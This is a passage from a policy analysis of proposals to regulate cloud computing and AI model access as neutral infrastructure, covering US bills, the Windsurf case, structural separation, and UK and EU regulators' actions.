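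The bill would also prohibit providers from knowingly letting a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, gain control of them. The 25% threshold applies here too, and every director would have to be a US citizen. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to complete a rule it proposed in January 2024, which would make infrastructure providers verify foreign customers' identities. Ramzanali would remove the rule's requirement that providers report the training of large AI models. Civil-society groups had objected that this requirement was hard to administer and did not address proven risks.

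The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, which creates no new regulator. Courts could order companies to stop violating it, and the FTC could seek civil penalties, although the bill doesn't specify an amount.

Injured customers and competitors could also sue for three times their losses plus legal fees. If the rival lab in the invented example proved that it should have paid $1.40 per chip-hour instead of $2.00, its loss on 10 million chip-hours would be $6 million and its award $18 million. A customer that depends on its provider may still hesitate to sue, but triple damages give it more reason to take the risk. Companies controlled by a foreign adversary could not bring these suits.

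### Neutrality for model developers

The cloud bill would not help a start-up that buys access to a model from a developer with a competing product. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose a similar duty for companies that sell access to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build applications. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 88% of what businesses spend on this access.

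Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up that sold a coding tool and relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion. Within a month Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it would lose direct access to certain Claude models. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some frustrated users left Windsurf for competitors. The OpenAI deal never closed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another company then bought Windsurf.

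Ramzanali and Rajan also note that Anthropic had its own coding product, Claude Code, which gave it another reason to weaken Windsurf. The case doesn't show which motive mattered more. A developer may have a good reason not to supply its main competitor, even if it would treat every other start-up fairly.

VPA's sample text for model developers prohibits "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination among similarly situated customers, a test taken from the Communications Act of 1934. The cloud bill is stricter because its ban lacks that qualification. Model developers could charge different prices for different levels of service and offer reasonable volume discounts. They would have to publish their prices. They could not charge customers for switching models, reserve scarce computing power for affiliates, or use an application's private business data to compete with it.

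Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That seems too confident, because Anthropic could have argued that a customer about to join OpenAI was not in the same position as other customers, or that its refusal was reasonable, and the text does not settle either point.

The draft also defines a foundation model so broadly that the term covers almost any machine-learning system, including a simple spam filter, and it sets no size threshold. The exception for security is badly worded. It says that nothing in the law requires a developer to protect against fraud or other illegal activity, but the paper's stated aim is to let developers do so. Ramzanali and Rajan leave the choice of enforcer to later drafters, who could pick the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission or a new agency.

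### A public cloud

Narechania and Sitaraman want a public cloud option partly to put pressure on the hyperscalers' prices and partly to serve researchers whose goals differ from those of private firms. They expect it to increase competition only marginally. They also suggest that universities, nonprofits and the government could jointly own a research cloud as a cooperative.

A possible starting point is the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that it could strengthen the hyperscalers by buying capacity from them, so they want it to run its own machines.

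According to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Joel Dodge, another VPA author, argues that the executive branch can use the Defense Production Act to acquire the hardware for a public cloud. This 1950 law lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones when national defence requires it. The president could therefore act without waiting for Congress to pass a cloud bill. The government would still need funding for the machines, and giving its orders priority would leave fewer chips for everyone else while supplies were short.

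Hardware might become cheaper if the AI industry collapsed. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that AI companies need about $650 billion in yearly revenue to justify their planned investment. OpenAI and Anthropic earned $17 billion between them in 2025, although by March 2026 each was earning at a rate of at least $19 billion a year. If investors lost confidence, some neoclouds and the special-purpose companies that own data centres could go bankrupt. National laboratories and state computing centres could then buy the buildings and chips at a discount, if Congress authorised it.

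Ramzanali warns public buyers not to push prices up by bidding against one another. They would also have to check the condition of the assets, since a data centre might be cheap because its chips are ageing. The hyperscalers have much more cash than the neoclouds, their smaller competitors, so a public cloud of this kind would probably consist of the neoclouds' assets.

### A Glass-Steagall for AI

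In the same paper, Ramzanali proposes a separation modeled on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 and much broader than the one in the 2025 bill. Glass-Steagall separated ordinary banks from investment banks after the Wall Street crash and forced J.P. Morgan to split in two. Congress repealed its main restrictions on common ownership in 1999.

The new rule would bar companies that develop AI models, or software that uses AI, from owning data centres, cloud services, chip businesses or power plants. It is partly meant to end circular spending between AI developers and their suppliers, which can make demand look stronger than it is. Ramzanali expects independent suppliers to have much less reason to pay for their customers' growth, so developers would have to persuade other investors to fund it.

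The paper is also clearer about Amazon than the bill is. AWS would become a separate company and keep its chip, energy and data-centre businesses, but it could not keep any shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. Amazon.com could keep Nova Act, a model that carries out tasks in a web browser. Alphabet would sell Google Cloud and its chip business, Microsoft would spin off Azure, and Nvidia would give up dozens of investments in AI companies. OpenAI would have to leave Stargate, its data-centre venture, and sell its stakes in the chip designer AMD and in CoreWeave.

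The exemption for private clouds would disappear. Meta could develop models or own data centres, but not both, and Google could no longer train Gemini on its own machines. Read literally, the rule would even apply to a bank that writes fraud-detection software and runs it in its own data centre.

Ramzanali would let companies keep models and applications together for now, because those markets are still changing and products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code depend on the same developer building both. A start-up in Windsurf's position would therefore still buy its model from a competitor, so it would need the neutrality rule even after the break-up.

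## Objections, rival approaches and the evidence

Some of VPA's critics think the cloud market works. Others agree that it fails but would regulate it differently, and one group of researchers is more interested in using cloud companies to monitor AI developers than in making those companies compete.

### The case for leaving the market alone

Joshua Levine's *How To Promote Greater Competition for Cloud Computing* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) argues that renting computing services has made it cheaper to start and run a business. Before the cloud, firms had to buy and house servers to store data. Levine accepts that antitrust agencies have a role but opposes new rules that would limit how cloud companies grow. He wants policy to encourage investment and let providers offer different products instead. His argument is strongest against interoperability rules, because a provider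 has less reason to invent an unusual service if it must connect it to everyone else's.

NetChoice (2023), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, told the FTC that cloud services are just one way for customers to meet their computing needs, not a separate market. If so, three-fifths of cloud spending is a much smaller share of the relevant market. Ramzanali cites two investors at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, who have discussed "repatriation", or moving computing back in house, because cloud bills were reducing the value of software companies. That supports NetChoice's claim that customers have an alternative, but also VPA's claim that they pay too much. Start-ups that train large models can rarely afford to do their computing in house.

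The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group that usually opposes antitrust intervention, argued to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that concentration alone is not evidence of harm, because a company can win a large share of a market with a better product or lower costs. The main disagreement is over why customers stay with AWS and Azure. Rules that make leaving easier will change little if customers stay because the services are better, but should lead many to move if they stay because leaving costs too much.

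### Utility regulation on other terms

The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, shares most of VPA's diagnosis but wants a dedicated regulator. Its *Engineering the Cloud Commons* proposes that this regulator audit and stress-test clouds, require environmental reporting and guarantee access on fair terms. The plan would also require the dominant technology companies to divest their cloud businesses. VPA's sample bill, by contrast, covers small providers too and relies on existing agencies and the courts. It leaves out energy and water use, which Ramzanali calls significant but outside the paper's scope.

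Open Markets would also steer government contracts away from the three largest providers, which VPA's bill doesn't attempt. Smaller providers consistently describe public procurement as a barrier, and some argue that governments don't tender contracts fairly, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*.

*Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with the states, whose public utility commissions already oversee electricity companies. The commissions would enforce open pricing, equal treatment and interoperability. The paper also raises concerns about cloud providers' power over speech. AWS suspended the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and VPA's neutrality duty might not have protected Parler, because the duty covers only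 "lawful and reasonable use". State commissions have long experience with utility prices, but several could impose conflicting terms on one cloud service, since a customer in Ohio may use machines in Virginia and Oregon at the same time.

Competition authorities have mostly considered milder tools than utility regulation. The OECD background note *Competition in the Provision of Cloud Computing Services* (2025) lists measures including data portability, interoperability, and transparent and fair business practices.

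### Clouds as checkpoints for AI safety

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies help governments regulate AI. Providers would secure AI systems against attack, keep records that policymakers can use, verify what customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules. They could do much of this without reading customers' data, because they already have information that can show whether a job is training or inference and how much computing it has used.

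The basic estimate is simple:

*operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of capacity used*

Suppose a customer rents 40,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% of capacity.

*40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations*

This run would have crossed the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations set by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A customer could also split the work between two cloud providers, and each would see only half of it.

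VPA disagrees with this group about reporting. Its bill would make providers check foreign customers' identities but would drop the proposed requirement to report large training runs. The duty to serve everyone could also conflict with providers' enforcement role. A provider could refuse a customer who had broken the law, but it might be sued for triple damages if it refused one on suspicion. More competition would also give the government more cloud providers to monitor. But separating cloud companies from AI labs might help, since a cloud company has less reason to overlook what a lab is doing if it doesn't own the lab.

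A reply to Ramzanali from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, agrees that the cloud is critical infrastructure but puts a different problem first. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) warns that China, which is short of computing power, could be getting it from American clouds. VPA's identity checks would help the government identify Chinese customers, but not learn what they are training.

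### Prices, investment and new clouds

Ramzanali accepts that computing has become cheaper but argues that the hyperscalers still earn more than regulators would expect in a competitive market. Prices can fall while profit margins rise. For example, if an hour of computing costs $3 to supply and sells for $4, the provider's margin is 25% of the price. If better chips then cut the cost to $1 and the provider lowers the price to $2, the customer pays half as much, but the margin rises to 50%.

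Investment is better evidence for VPA's opponents. The hyperscalers are building data centres rapidly, and spending on cloud infrastructure rose 55% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, whereas a textbook monopolist would restrict supply to keep prices high. This leaves VPA with only a narrower complaint, about who gets the new capacity and on what terms.

The neoclouds are less independent than they look. CoreWeave was worth about $48 billion in May 2025, roughly a fortieth of the value of a hyperscaler's parent company, and its customers included Microsoft and Alphabet. When Microsoft rents CoreWeave's chips, it gains capacity to sell, but its customers don't gain another supplier. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that neoclouds need, has invested in CoreWeave and in a competitor, Nebius. Still, large developers have other options. Anthropic, for example, also buys computing from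 suppliers other than the three hyperscalers.

Britain's CMA has produced some of the best official evidence that the cloud market works badly. It found that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. Both companies rejected its conclusions, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*. But the findings mostly concern ordinary business customers. The CMA thought AI had so far had a limited influence on cloud competition, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*, although it expected that influence to grow. The CMA's evidence therefore supports VPA's general diagnosis better than its claims about AI developers.

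### What Britain and the European Union have done

The CMA opened its investigation in October 2023 and published its final decision on 31 July 2025. According to its *Cloud services market investigation*, the decision recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them.

On 31 March 2026, the CMA's board shelved the cloud cases, a decision that Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* describes as surprising. Instead of facing investigation, AWS and Microsoft made voluntary promises to lower egress fees, make switching easier and improve interoperability, as Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* reports. The CMA also decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, partly because of licensing terms that may restrict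 competition in the cloud. Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* reported that this investigation would start in May 2026.

The British case took almost two and a half years to produce non-binding promises, which supports VPA's argument for writing duties into a statute. But the regulator also decided, after a long inquiry, that it could get some of what it wanted without formal rules, and VPA's bill would not allow that choice.

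The EU has gone further on switching with its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. Cloud contracts can require at most two months' notice from a departing customer, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. Providers may charge only their costs for switching until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. They can still recover their costs when a customer regularly moves data between two clouds, whereas VPA would make those transfers free.

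The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. On 25 June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers, even though they missed the usual thresholds for users and revenue (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Commission had found that they were the EU's two largest cloud providers. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report of a draft decision, but November passed without an announcement. By 6 December two unnamed sources had told Reuters that the designations were coming, but the Commission had not confirmed this (Pritchard, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, 2026).

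| Measure | Providers covered | Fees for leaving | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VPA's sample bill | All sellers of infrastructure and platforms | Banned | Required |
| UK promises (voluntary) | AWS and Microsoft | Lower | None |
| EU Data Act (in force) | Cloud providers with EU customers | Banned from 12 January 2027 | None |
| DMA (designation pending) | AWS and Azure | Free data portability | Possible only after repeated breaches |

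By March 2024 all three hyperscalers had said they would waive egress fees for customers who left completely. Their combined share of cloud spending was first published as about two-thirds for late 2023 and was 61% in the third quarter of 2026, but a change in how analysts count Microsoft probably explains much of the fall. Free exit alone has weakened the hyperscalers' hold on the market slightly at most. Ramzanali expected this because customers face other obstacles to switching. The International Center for Law and Economics could read the same figures as a sign that customers are content. The Data Act's wider switching rules should be a better test, but they have been in force for little more than a year.

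### Separation and the money for AI labs

Neither Britain nor the EU has made a hyperscaler sell its cloud, so the evidence on separation is mostly theory and history.

One theoretical objection to VPA's case is that when separate companies at two layers both have market power, each adds a markup. Suppose an AI application uses $20 of computing per customer each month, and at a price of *p* dollars it attracts 100 − *p* thousand customers. A company that owned both the cloud and the application would earn the most by charging $60. If the two were separate, the cloud company would charge the application company $60 for the computing, and the application company would charge the public $80. The number of customers would fall from 40,000 to 20,000.

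Competition between applications would remove the second markup and bring the price back to about $60. The two companies could also agree that the developer pays a fixed monthly fee and buys computing at its $20 cost. The developer's average price per unit would then fall as it bought more, so VPA's ban on volume discounts would probably rule out this contract, and the ban may therefore work badly with separation.

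Ramzanali draws on a history that credits the government's antitrust efforts to separate IBM, AT&T and Microsoft with helping innovation. Only AT&T was broken up. The government dropped its case against IBM in 1982, and in 2001 an appeals court overturned the order to split Microsoft. Those two cases are better evidence that legal pressure can change a company's behaviour than that separation works.

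A more immediate worry is that start-ups would lose funding. Hyperscalers invest in start-ups at rates comparable to those of the largest venture capital firms, and Microsoft and Alphabet together bought 39 AI companies in the decade to 2023. Under VPA's bill, a cloud company could no longer make such acquisitions or investments, except perhaps wholly passive investments. Founders would lose likely buyers as well as backers, which could also put off other investors. Amazon without AWS could still invest, but it would have only about 40% of its recent operating income. Anthropic can now sell shares to the public, so the loss would fall mainly on labs too young to do that.

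### Discounts and free credits

The argument for committed-spend discounts is that they lower costs for customers. The CMA's investigation gave this some support, as it did not find that the discounts were harming competition in Britain. Ramzanali wrote after the CMA's decision but relied on earlier work by Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, which had raised concerns about the discounts and referred the market to the CMA.

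Who would lose from a ban depends on what providers do with their list prices. Suppose a cloud lists computing at $1.00 an hour. Large customers buy 80% of the hours at 25% off, and small ones buy the rest at the full price. The average is then $0.80:

*(80% × $0.75) + (20% × $1.00) = $0.80*

If the cloud provider charged everyone $0.80 an hour and sold the same number of hours, small customers would save 20% and large ones would pay about 7% more. A start-up using free credits would pay $0.80 an hour instead of nothing. The bill would not require the provider to lower its list price, so small customers might not save anything.

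The credit ban would also cover credits for public bodies. In August 2025 AWS offered US federal agencies up to $1 billion in discounts, including credits. A narrower rule could allow credits but forbid providers to demand exclusivity in return. Start-ups would keep most of the help, though small cloud providers would still struggle to match the hyperscalers' credits.

### Equal treatment when chips are scarce

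Nie and colleagues think neutrality suits the cloud because computing power is easy to measure and, unlike web search, the service isn't personalised. But an hour on one chip is not always worth the same as an hour on another. A lab that needs 8,000 chips wired together for training cannot use 8,000 scattered across the country.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 chips. Two labs want 8,000 each, and 100 start-ups want 40 each. If the labs order first, a queue would give one lab all the chips it wants, the other lab 2,000, and the start-ups none. Proportional cuts would give everyone half of what they asked for and roughly double the length of the labs' training runs. An auction would favour the customers with the most money. Each method applies one published rule to every customer, so a court could find all three neutral.

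In response, Ramzanali proposes banning specific practices and making providers publish how they set priorities in a shortage. Customers could then catch a provider that broke its own rule to help an affiliate, but they would find it harder to challenge a rule written to suit that affiliate, such as priority for orders of more than 5,000 chips. A 2021 US bill on online platforms would have required the FTC and the Justice Department to issue joint guidelines, and the cloud would need something similar.

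Leaving the details to an agency also has risks. The Federal Communications Commission repeatedly adopted and repealed network neutrality rules as its leadership changed, until a court rejected their legal basis in January 2025. The duty VPA proposes would be in a statute, which is harder to reverse than an agency rule.

### Critical infrastructure status

In *Why a Critical Infrastructure Designation for Cloud Won’t Enhance Security*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Yinuo Geng argues that the designation would add little. The term "cloud" covers many kinds of company, and its boundaries keep changing. Many breaches also begin when customers misconfigure their storage. Geng would rather give hospitals, power companies and others in already designated sectors better training and clearer contracts with their cloud providers.

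The Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud as Critical Infrastructure* adds that companies may take more risks if they expect a government rescue. It suggests measurable standards instead, such as a guaranteed level of availability each month.

Ramzanali replies that the existing sectors already overlap and that designations rarely include precise definitions. Information technology is a designated sector, but Ramzanali considers the cloud important enough to be its own. That status would help agencies share warnings and could let the government direct cloud capacity to defence.

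The two sides disagree more deeply about incentives. Geng expects competition to make providers recover quickly from failures. The security experts Bruce Schneier and Trey Herr, whom Ramzanali cites, think the market's structure gives providers too little reason to compete on security. In one of Ramzanali's examples, Russian hackers exploited weaknesses in Azure itself. In another, the 2019 theft of data on 100 million Capital One applicants and customers involved a firewall that the bank had misconfigured on AWS. A designation would not have fixed either fault, and Geng is probably right that it would do little for security directly. It would also impose little burden, because VPA attaches no new standards to it.

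### Public opinion and Congress

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator commissioned a poll from the research firm SSRS to accompany its first paper. SSRS surveyed 1,006 people between 8 and 11 September 2023, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. *New Poll* (2023) reports that 76% would support regulating Amazon, Microsoft and Google as public utilities. The release describes them as "the companies in control of the enormous cloud computing processing power AI requires".

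That description encourages agreement, and the summary of the question mentions no drawbacks, such as higher prices or less investment. Support was 73% for a public cloud to compete with the companies and 68% for breaking up the big AI companies. Separation, VPA's first choice, was therefore the least popular of the three. The lowest figure in the release, 62%, came from a question about government AI experts that did include a counterargument. The poll is good evidence that Americans distrusted large technology companies in 2023, but weak evidence that they would support this bill after hearing the case against it.

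Congress has heard VPA's case through Ramzanali's testimony in both chambers, but no part of the sample bill appears to have become law. In *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, Ramzanali wrote that policymakers had "so far failed to regulate the cloud industry". Several of the bill's ideas came from earlier proposals that also failed to pass. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021 would have separated large platforms from businesses that created conflicts of interest, and the House version of the ACCESS Act would have required data portability and interoperability. Both had bipartisan support. A more modest bill in 2024 would have required the Defense Department to consider using several clouds where that was feasible and advantageous.
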